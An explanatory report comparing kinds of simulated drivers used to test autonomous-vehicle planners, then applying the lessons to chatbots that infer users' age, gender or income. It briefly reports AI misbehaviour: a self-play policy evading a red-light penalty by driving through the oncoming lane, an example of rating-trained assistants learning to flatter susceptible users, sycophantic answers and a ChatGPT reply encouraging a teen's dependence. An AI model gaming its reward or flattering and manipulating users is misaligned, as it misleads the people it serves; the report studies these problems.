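The three ways of handling the ramp compared earlier have expected costs of 40, 10 and 8.5, before counting the cost of any probes. The table shows these figures beside the results of two common kinds of simulation.

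| Planner | Drivers in the merge example | Rule-based drivers | Replayed recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always merges ahead | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Always waits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edges over twice, then decides | 8.5 | 10 | 10 |

The rule-based drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). They ignore the vehicle until it is in their lane and then always brake in time, so edging over gets no reaction and merging ahead never fails. In the replayed recording, the ramp was empty and the driver held speed, so the replayed driver does the same whatever the vehicle does. The most reckless planner scores best among the rule-based drivers, and neither simulation shows an advantage for the planner that is best in the example.

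### Four kinds of simulated driver

The simplest simulated driver repeats a recorded path. If the tested vehicle brakes where the original car did not, a replayed car may hit it from behind, although a real driver would have slowed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) therefore count the collisions that the tested vehicle caused separately. One of their policies caused only about a third of its collisions. Replay also hides failures, because if the recorded driver made room for the original car, the replayed car makes the same room even when the tested vehicle has done nothing to prompt it.

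Rule-based drivers do react, and the nuPlan benchmark, with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, uses IDM drivers for its reactive tests. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) found that these drivers leave large gaps and yield early, which hides a planner's pushiness. They also brake too hard when a car merges, which creates emergencies that an attentive person would have avoided. Sunberg and Kochenderfer counted hard brakes, which is one way to detect pushiness that never causes a crash.

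Learned drivers are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues used one called SMART, which works much like a language model. It has a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements and predicts each car's next one every half second, taking all nearby traffic into account. To make their tests repeatable, the researchers always selected the most probable movement. If 60% of people would yield in a given position, every simulated driver there yields, so the test omits the 40% who would not. Learned drivers can also make mistakes that people rarely make. When Cornelisse and colleagues let a version of SMART control every car, the collision rate was 6.1%.

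In self-play, one network controls all the cars and learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The cars react to each other, but they may settle on conventions that no human driver shares. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a network rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Tests among such cars miss any failure that appears only when another driver follows different conventions.

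### Accuracy on recordings and quality of driving

In open-loop tests of a predictor, researchers compare its predicted paths with the paths the recorded cars took. In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle acts on the predictions, and its actions change what happens next.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested ten predictors, ranging from a formula that assumes constant speed to large neural networks, with two planners in an interactive simulator. They scored the resulting driving on safety, speed and smoothness. Driving performance correlated strongly with prediction accuracy measured during the simulated drives, but had no strong correlation with accuracy on recordings.

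A predictor's accuracy on recorded traffic may not show how well a vehicle will drive with it, mainly because its predictions change the traffic. If it predicts that a highway driver will yield, the vehicle merges, and the driver responds to a car that isn't in the recording. Computing time also matters. Tran and colleagues found that a fast, rough predictor can be more useful than an accurate one whose forecasts arrive late.

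Average error can also hide rare, large mistakes. Suppose one predictor is wrong by 0.5 metres in 95 of 100 moments and by 10 metres in the five moments when a driver closes a gap. Its average error is 0.975 metres. A second predictor that is always wrong by 1 metre has a slightly higher average error but is far more useful on a ramp.

A similar mismatch affects whole planners. The nuPlan benchmark has an open-loop score for how closely a planner's intended path matches the recorded human's, and closed-loop scores for safety, progress and comfort. The table shows some of the scores listed by Hagedorn and colleagues, out of 100. The closed-loop scores are for replayed traffic.

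| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned; receives no data on other cars) | 86 | 50 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 89 | 85 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid (the rules plus a learned forecast) | 84 | 93 |

PDM-Open's only inputs are its own motion and the centre line of its route, yet its planned paths are more like a human driver's than those of PDM-Closed, which drives far better. Much of ordinary driving is carrying on as before, and a planner can imitate that without any information about other people. Across the ten planners scored on both similarity to human paths and driving performance, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

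Later studies of predictors reached similar conclusions. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) found that greater open-loop accuracy does not always improve driving, and that the consistency of predictions from one moment to the next also matters. Some models drove as well or better with up to 86% of their parameters removed. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) scores predictors on both accuracy and diversity, meaning whether they cover all the directions in which a car might go. This combined score tracked closed-loop driving performance better than the usual error measures did.

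### The same planners in different traffic

A weakness of closed-loop scores is that they depend on how the other simulated drivers behave. Hagedorn and colleagues tested more than a dozen planners on nuPlan, first among IDM drivers and then among SMART drivers, and nearly all the scores fell. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM drivers with a different learned model, and most learned planners scored higher. The table shows both studies' results on a set of difficult scenes.

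| Planner | IDM drivers (Hagedorn) | SMART drivers (Hagedorn) | IDM drivers (Peng) | Other learned drivers (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitates people) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates people) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| Recorded human's path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two studies' results are within a point of each other among IDM drivers, so the difference comes from the learned traffic. PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points among SMART drivers but loses to it by 6 among Peng's drivers.

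The last row, which replays the original driver's path without adjusting it to the simulated traffic, suggests why. It can score well only if the other cars move much as they did in the recording. Peng and colleagues let their model control only the cars that interact most with the vehicle, while the rest follow their recorded paths. Their traffic therefore probably stays closer to the recording, which would favour planners trained to imitate recorded people. Staying close to a recording makes traffic realistic in one way, but it also makes for an easier test of how a planner copes when people respond to it.

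Even IDM traffic does not consistently help or harm planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, warns that it may favour a planner that also uses the IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues found that it can instead harm such a planner, because neither car takes account of the next lane, so neither anticipates a lane change. In some types of scene, replacing the IDM traffic with SMART traffic raised the IDM planner's score by up to 12%.

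### Learning to drive among varied copies

Self-play is a way to prepare a vehicle for many kinds of driver without modelling any of them in advance. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which one network controls all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world.

Each simulated driver earns rewards for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying signals. The weights on these rewards vary at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling but no other driver's. It must respond to other vehicles based only on their size, position, direction and speed.

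A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had never trained on human driving. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed the Waymax collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) drove into the policy's vehicle or because the scene began with a collision already under way.

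In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, the paper notes that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence about real roads because every car in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set to put safety first. The paper also describes the nuPlan and Waymax results as driving among humans, but the IDM controlled the other cars in both. None of these tests measured how people react to the policy.

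Gigaflow still seriously challenges the idea that a vehicle needs an explicit estimate of each driver's type. Its network has no memory, so it cannot build up an estimate of a driver over several seconds as a Bayesian filter does. The current scene contains some evidence of past behaviour, since a driver who has just slowed is travelling more slowly and has left a longer gap. This evidence was enough for Gigaflow to achieve top scores on all three benchmarks.

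The benchmarks may give little reward for recognising driver styles. IDM drivers lack variety, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a planner gains little from inferring how they differ. *CaRL* (2025) supports this reading. Its planner, trained among IDM drivers with a thousandth of Gigaflow's data, scored 93.1 on nuPlan, against Gigaflow's 93.8. The nuPlan score therefore cannot show whether Gigaflow's varied drivers helped. A better test would use varied drivers and compare a policy that receives their hidden preferences with one that does not, much as Sunberg and Kochenderfer did with their all-knowing planner.

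*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows what can go wrong with self-play. It describes an attempt to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu, using networks about a tenth the size. The better of its two policies collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The simulator penalised cars for running a red light only if they crossed a line spanning the lane into the junction, so this policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

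The researchers then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had to give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. When they hid the give-way lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to decide who goes first without the rule that human drivers rely on. This works when both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect to have priority.

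Variety among the simulated drivers did not make them all safe either. During training, 49% of collisions involved a driver from the tenth who cared least about avoiding them. About 19% of random pairs would include such a driver, which makes those pairs roughly four times as likely to collide as others. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a crash depends on both drivers, and that one driver cannot always prevent one alone. Their experiment leaves open whether a policy that recognised careless drivers earlier would have stayed further away from them.

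### Training with one population and testing with another

The most direct way to check whether a policy depends on its training partners is to test it with different ones. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a self-play policy with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then tested it in 10,000 new scenes, among copies of itself and among replayed humans. They also trained policies among replayed humans and tested those in self-play. The table also includes the largest change that Hagedorn and colleagues found for CaRL.

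| Training partners | Measure | With the training partners | With other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | Collisions | 1.0% | 2.7% (replayed humans) |
| Copies, plus 30 minutes of human data | Collisions | 0.2% | 2.0% (replayed humans) |
| Replayed humans | At-fault collisions | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.2% (copies) |
| IDM drivers (CaRL, dense lane changes) | Score out of 100 | 66 | 29 (SMART drivers) |

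Every policy did worse among unfamiliar drivers. Some of the increase in collisions in the first row comes from replayed cars that cannot brake, but the policy was at fault in 2.1% of the scenes with replayed humans, which is still twice its total collision rate among copies of itself. The third row shows that training on real recordings does not prepare a policy for all drivers either, perhaps because replayed drivers never respond to what the policy does.

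CaRL's drop is the largest and the least certain. It comes from only ten dense scenes, and at medium density the same change of traffic raised CaRL's score from 38 to 49. PDM-Closed uses rules that were not trained among any drivers, and its score also fell in the dense scenes, from 62 to 46, so part of CaRL's drop reflects harder traffic rather than unfamiliar drivers.

The second row describes a possible remedy. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for straying too far from that network's choices. At-fault collisions among replayed humans fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. With three hours of data, the rate was 0.6% and the collisions were milder, with only 2% changing a car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 23% for pure self-play.

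Much of the improvement seems to come from more patient driving. The pure self-play policy completed its drives in an average of 3.8 seconds and squeezed through narrow gaps, while policies with human data took 6.4 seconds, kept longer distances and yielded more. Adding human data also raised the share of scenes in which the policy left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%, which cancels part of the safety gain. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human driving, but uses a large model of recorded traffic instead of a small sample.

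These tests, like Sunberg and Kochenderfer's, vary the other drivers only in simulation. A drop in performance between two simulated populations is good evidence that a policy is fragile, but finding no drop is weaker evidence that the policy would cope with human drivers.

### Measuring how realistic simulated drivers are

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public benchmark that tests how realistically simulated drivers behave. It compares their behaviour with recorded traffic and combines measures of motion, interaction and use of the road into one realism score between 0 and 1.

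| Simulated drivers | Realism score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.62 | Hagedorn and colleagues |
| Gigaflow | 0.62 | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
| Self-play, no human data | 0.68 | Cornelisse and colleagues |
| Self-play, 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | Cornelisse and colleagues |
| SMART, fine-tuned in simulation | 0.755 | Cornelisse and colleagues |

The three groups ran separate evaluations, so small differences between their results mean little. In Cornelisse's results, using more than 30 minutes of human data did not improve realism. The most realistic drivers were not the safest, since the fine-tuned SMART model was at fault in collisions in 1.6% of scenes with replayed humans.

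A higher total score also does not necessarily mean better interactions. Hagedorn and colleagues list a total of 0.76 for the standard SMART model and 0.62 for the IDM. Both score 0.48 for motion. SMART leads by 0.86 to 0.56 on measures such as staying on the road, but only by 0.80 to 0.72 on interactions, which matter more for a study of merging.

Matching recorded traffic does not show how simulated drivers respond to a vehicle that behaves differently from the recorded one. *ReactSim-Bench* tests this in 2,636 scenes where the autonomous vehicle departs from its recorded speed, direction or position across the road. It checks whether the surrounding drivers avoid the vehicle and each other, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways. Simulated drivers need to do all of this, but a driver who always makes room could pass every check. A study of merging would also need to check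 how often the simulated drivers refuse to make room.

### Waymo's virtual human driver

A simulated human can also take the autonomous vehicle's place, to show how well a person would have handled the same danger. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced Reference Driver (ReD), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology for this purpose. ReD represents a careful and competent driver, a stricter standard than an average driver who may be tired or looking at a phone.

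Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, estimates when an attentive person would start to react to a threat. ReD simulates the whole response. It updates its beliefs as the situation develops, accounts for uncertainty about what other road users intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. Active inference, the theory behind ReD, models human driving as an effort to minimise surprise. For example, a car that creeps out of a driveway and then stops would surprise a driver who expected it to keep going.

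Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its software avoids crashes. The process is automatic, so it could cover thousands of scenarios without people labelling each one. If ReD avoids a simulated crash and Waymo's software does not, engineers have a clear case to investigate. If both crash, the result is reassuring only to the extent that ReD reacts as a good driver would, since a reference driver that reacts too slowly makes any software look better.

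The work appeared in *Nature Communications*, but Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely ReD's timing and choice of manoeuvre match those of real people. Waymo calls the model realistic and quotes praise from Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference. The most useful validation would compare ReD with people facing the same emergencies in a driving simulator or in recorded near misses, including cases not used to build the model. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can run that comparison.

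## What carries over to other agents that infer human types

Chatbots also can't directly observe the aims and habits of the people they deal with. A chatbot's language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and text contains many clues about who wrote it. The model can therefore adapt its answers to a user's apparent age or income even if no engineer designed it to estimate either. Similarly, the learned trajectory predictors described earlier may respond to a driver's impatience without a labelled estimate of it.

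### What language models infer about their users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, searched for such estimates inside Meta's chatbot model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They used two language models to write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in that activity by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to pick a category. The best probes picked the right category in 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training.

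In a second test, the researchers left the user's question unchanged but shifted the model's internal activity towards one type of user or its opposite. They did this for 30 questions per attribute, and another language model, GPT-4, matched the answers to the intended types in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available.

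The probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without access to the chatbot's internal activity.

| Attribute | Probe on the model's activity (Chen) | Wording alone (Garg) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

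The language models had written the conversations to display these attributes, so a probe could succeed by detecting only their wording. Some of the driving-style classifiers described earlier had a similar flaw because they largely reproduced the rules behind their own labels. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot establish that the chatbot has a model of its user, but does not argue that it lacks one. The Hawaii test is better evidence because it measures changes in the chatbot's answers, but the researchers may have changed the chatbot's internal activity more than an ordinary conversation would.

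Chen and colleagues also had 19 people ask the chatbot about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while a dashboard displayed the probes' estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the rate on the artificial conversations. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but a group this small, made up mostly of students or researchers, cannot show how large that gap is in general. In several cases, the estimate was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. For example, the chatbot suggested dresses to one man while the dashboard classed him as female. These cases suggest the probes had picked up something that affected the answers.

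Later work separated the effect of what users say about themselves from that of stereotypes about their interests. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three open models. Each simulated user began with an introduction, which sometimes mentioned a demographic group, and then asked for advice in six more turns. Some users mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men or miso soup with Asian people. When users had not described themselves, these mentions moved all three models' estimates of the user's group towards the stereotype, especially for gender and race. For some groups the effect persisted even when users had said they belonged to a different one, and all three models sometimes inferred a gender other than the one a user had stated.

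This is poor inference, and it irritates the user. Suppose that 99% of people who say they are women are women, and that a man is 1.5 times as likely as a woman to mention each of six stereotypically male interests. Even if the six clues were independent, a user who says she is a woman and mentions all six would still have about a 90% chance of being one, because the odds would fall only from 99 to 1 to about 8.7 to 1.

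*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to distrust some of these measurements. Probes trained on explicit statements about the user worked almost perfectly on similar statements but failed to detect what models infer from natural conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on explicit introductions, but they also measured how probable each model rated different descriptions of the user and examined the models' answers, so their findings do not depend on the probes alone.

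The inferences matter most when they change the advice a user gets. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested models on questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently affected the answers. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who described the same symptoms, and they recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones.

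### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI also estimates one user type explicitly. In January 2026, *Our approach to age prediction* announced that a separate model would predict whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general conversation topics as an input. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later.

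OpenAI now automatically puts accounts that the model classes as under 18 into a restricted mode, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The mode limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay and adds study tools. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to this safer version.

An adult in the wrong mode can appeal by submitting a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, although OpenAI does not offer this to every account. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. Once Persona verifies a user, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. The appeal replaces an inference with much more direct evidence, which a vehicle on a ramp cannot request.

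OpenAI's default follows the same logic as the merge, where merging requires a 90% probability that the driver will yield. Suppose giving a minor the adult version does 100 units of harm, giving an adult the teen version does 10, and correct decisions do none. If p is the probability that the user is an adult, the expected harm is 100 × (1 − p) for the adult version and 10p for the teen version. The adult version is better only when p is above 100/110, or about 91%. If giving a minor the adult version did 1,000 units of harm, the threshold would be about 99%.

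With the first threshold and a population that is 90% adult, every new account would start in teen mode and stay there until there was some evidence that the user was an adult. OpenAI's announcement and help page do not give its threshold.

A single age category also triggers many protections, though a wrong guess about age does more harm for some than for others. If a needless homework reminder does an adult 1 unit of harm and a missing one does a teenager 2, the software should stop the reminders once p, the probability that the user is an adult, exceeds 67%. It should require far stronger evidence that the user is an adult before allowing sexual roleplay. A merging vehicle can set a separate threshold for each manoeuvre, and an assistant could do the same for each feature.

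OpenAI's two pages do not give error rates either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-18 users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure is second-hand and predates the August launch of the teen mode, so the current rate may differ.

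ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers stuck in the restricted version but does not establish how common this is. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so if 900 million are adults, a 1% error rate would restrict 9 million of them.

The main outside test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers posed as teenagers on accounts registered to adults, and ChatGPT never moved those accounts into teen mode. Fowler (2026) adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot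 replied by discussing what people are like at 13, but the accounts stayed in the adult category.

This test cannot give an overall error rate, because the accounts may have looked adult in other ways, such as their times of use. But an explicit statement of age should be strong evidence. Suppose an account starts with a 95% probability of belonging to an adult, and that one adult in 1,000 would write "I'm 13", perhaps as a joke or in a story, compared with one minor in ten. The statement cuts the odds that the user is an adult from 19:1 to 0.19:1, or a probability of 16%, which is far below either threshold above.

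The chatbot adjusted its replies to the stated age, but the account's category did not change. A vehicle has the same problem when its predictor detects that a driver may not yield but passes only the most likely path to the planner.

OpenAI disputes the assessment, objecting that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). That could explain missing alerts to parents, but it does not address age prediction. OpenAI also helps fund Common Sense Media. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or who gave a false age. Logged-out users are harder to detect because there is no account history to learn from.

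### When the model of a person is wrong

An assistant that infers people's preferences from their actions needs a model of how preferences lead to actions, and that model will always be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) found that, in the worst case, small biases in a person's behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Simulated and human data supported the theory.

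A simple case with the Boltzmann rule shows how both results can hold. If someone chooses between two actions and β is 1, the difference in reward between them is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first. A person who chooses the first action 1% of the time appears to value it 4.6 units less than the alternative. At 0.01%, the difference is 9.2 units, so a change in behaviour of less than one percentage point doubles the inferred dislike, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. If p stays between 10% and 90%, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.11.

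The worst case therefore depends on actions that people almost never take. Designers should be wary of letting software infer how strongly someone dislikes an option just because they have not chosen it.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested a more ordinary mistake, applying the Boltzmann rule to people who systematically depart from it. In randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car, using the wrong model did much more damage than the irrational behaviour. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a better one farther away. Software that assumes they considered both infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more.

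An assistant could misjudge a student in the same way. If the student asks for quick answers at midnight before every deadline, the assistant may infer that they don't care about explanations. More late-night requests would make the assistant more confident but no more accurate, just as watching a nervous driver for longer did on the ramp.

### Learning to influence the user

A best-response planner influences other drivers whenever that helps it arrive sooner, and companies can create a similar incentive by training an assistant to earn high ratings from its users.

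Suppose that 80% of users prefer frank answers and 20% prefer flattery. The first group rates a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the second rates them 0.5 and 0.9. An assistant that cannot tell the groups apart averages 0.74 if it is frank with everyone and 0.50 if it flatters everyone, so training favours frankness. An assistant that can identify the second group and flatters only them averages 0.82. Better inference has made it less honest with the people most open to flattery. The company might not notice, because ratings have risen and most users still get frank answers.

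Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and Chen and colleagues note that it can depend on a user's political and demographic attributes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found a pattern that fits this description, in which answers to factual political questions were more likely to lean conservative for older users and liberal for younger ones. The models might have learned this from ratings or from associations between age and politics in ordinary text.

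An agent's influence on a user can also distort its estimate of that user. If a chatbot mistakes a man for a woman and recommends dresses, he may ask about one out of politeness or curiosity, and his question looks like further evidence that he is a woman. A vehicle's probing can mislead it about a driver in the same way.

Emotional dependence is a particular worry with teenagers, and OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT from encouraging it. According to Fowler, when a tester on a teen account wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me". One reply does not establish that training taught ChatGPT to keep users talking. A company could test for this by comparing how different types of users spend their time before and after a change to the model.

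Engineers could try to limit an assistant's influence on its users with a penalty like the courtesy term, but the baseline is harder to define than it is for drivers. A highway driver would probably have held speed for the next few seconds, but nobody knows what a user's opinions would have become after six months without the assistant.

### Which lessons have been tested

Five lessons from driving could plausibly apply to assistants, but they have very different support.

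| Lesson | Evidence from vehicles and robots | Support for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the whole belief, not the likeliest type | Safer and more successful lane changes in simulation | Analogy |
| Require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm | Follows from the arithmetic of expected cost | Same arithmetic; OpenAI's default applies it, without published results |
| Keep a default that is safe for every type | Few or no collisions in simulation, at some cost in speed | In use for age prediction, with failures in outside tests |
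| Watch for signs that the model does not fit | Simulated driving, and a simulated drone among recorded walkers | Experiments confirm the danger of a wrong model; the remedy is an analogy |
| Limit probing and influence | Simulator studies show that influence works, not that limits do | Analogy, with sycophancy as a warning |

Acting on the whole belief, rather than only on the most likely type, should be easier for an assistant than for a vehicle. One answer can serve several types of user, while a car cannot merge both ahead of another driver and behind. Suppose the chatbot estimates an 80% chance that the person asking about Hawaii has little money. Leaving out direct flights makes the answer 10 points worse for a richer user. At a 20% chance of a richer user, the expected loss is 2 points. Including both kinds of flight makes the answer slightly longer, which loses 1 point for everyone.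 The fuller answer is true, and it is better on average even though the estimate is probably right.

The arithmetic behind the second lesson applies to any decision where one mistake is worse than another, so it depends less on cars and chatbots being alike. Quantifying how bad each mistake is can be difficult. A hard brake and a few seconds of delay can at least be measured, but a company has to make a moral judgement to weigh a minor's exposure to sexual content against an adult's loss of access.

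A default also needs testing on the people it is meant to protect. Fowler reports that in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of the responses that needed a crisis resource before the teen mode launched, and in 23% afterwards. The comparison cannot separate the mode's effect from that of other changes to ChatGPT over the same weeks. But it is a reason not to assume that the restricted version is a harmless default for uncertain cases, just as hard braking is not a harmless default for a vehicle.

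The drone experiment described earlier gives some support for monitoring poor fit outside driving. An assistant could do this by resetting its estimate to "unknown" when a user's statements contradict it. Neplenbroek and colleagues countered stereotypes by using a probe to steer a model's internal activity back towards the identity the user had stated. This corrects a known contradiction, but it would not detect a user whom none of the model's categories describe.

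### Where assistants differ from vehicles

A chatbot can ask its user a question, but a car cannot ask another driver one in the middle of a merge. Suppose 60% of users who ask about a topic are beginners and 40% are experts, and that an explanation at the wrong level carries a penalty of 10. Treating everyone as a beginner gives an expected penalty of 4. Asking users their level first, at a penalty of 1, reduces the total to 1 if they answer honestly. *PrefDisco* (2025) treats such questioning as a series of decisions about what to ask next, much like a planner's choice of probes. Unlike a driver whom a vehicle nudges, the user knows they are being asked and can decline to answer.

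Asking users works less well when they gain by lying. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT has a reason to give a false birthday, so OpenAI has to look at behaviour as well. Even an honest answer helps little if the agent later overrides it with a guess, as sometimes happened when stereotypes outweighed users' stated gender.

Asking questions can also remove the need to infer a sensitive trait. A chatbot that helps book flights can ask for a user's budget instead of inferring their income, which is only a rough guide to what they want to spend. A driving planner estimates the gap a driver prefers because the gap directly affects the merge. In *PrefDisco*, the attributes describe the explanation a user wants, such as whether to use analogies, and only a few matter for each task.

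An assistant's mistakes are harder to notice than an autonomous vehicle's. The Zoox robotaxi's wrong prediction ended in a collision, and Google changed its software after one of its cars hit a bus. A user who reads that there are no direct flights to Hawaii may book a connecting flight without realizing the answer was wrong. One woman in the study by Chen and colleagues found out that she got better answers when the assistant treated her as a man, but only because the dashboard let her change that setting.

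Companies therefore have to search for these errors by asking the same question with different clues about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that these clues led to inconsistent conclusions. A test that uses only names could miss a bias that appears when people write in dialect.

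The last difference is how long an estimate is kept. A vehicle can discard its belief about a driver once the other car is out of sight, but the age category ChatGPT assigns to a user stays with the account. An assistant can therefore collect far more evidence than a vehicle can on a ramp, but one mistake can affect many conversations, and old evidence can remain in use after the user's circumstances have changed. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used personalised language models over time, but its models used only what participants had stated about themselves. It names the effects of inferred attributes as an important gap.

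An adult can check ChatGPT's age category in the settings and may be able to appeal. Users usually have no such page for the estimates inside a language model, so they cannot see or correct them. In the dashboard study, five of the 19 participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about their privacy. Participants still wanted to see the inferences, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7.
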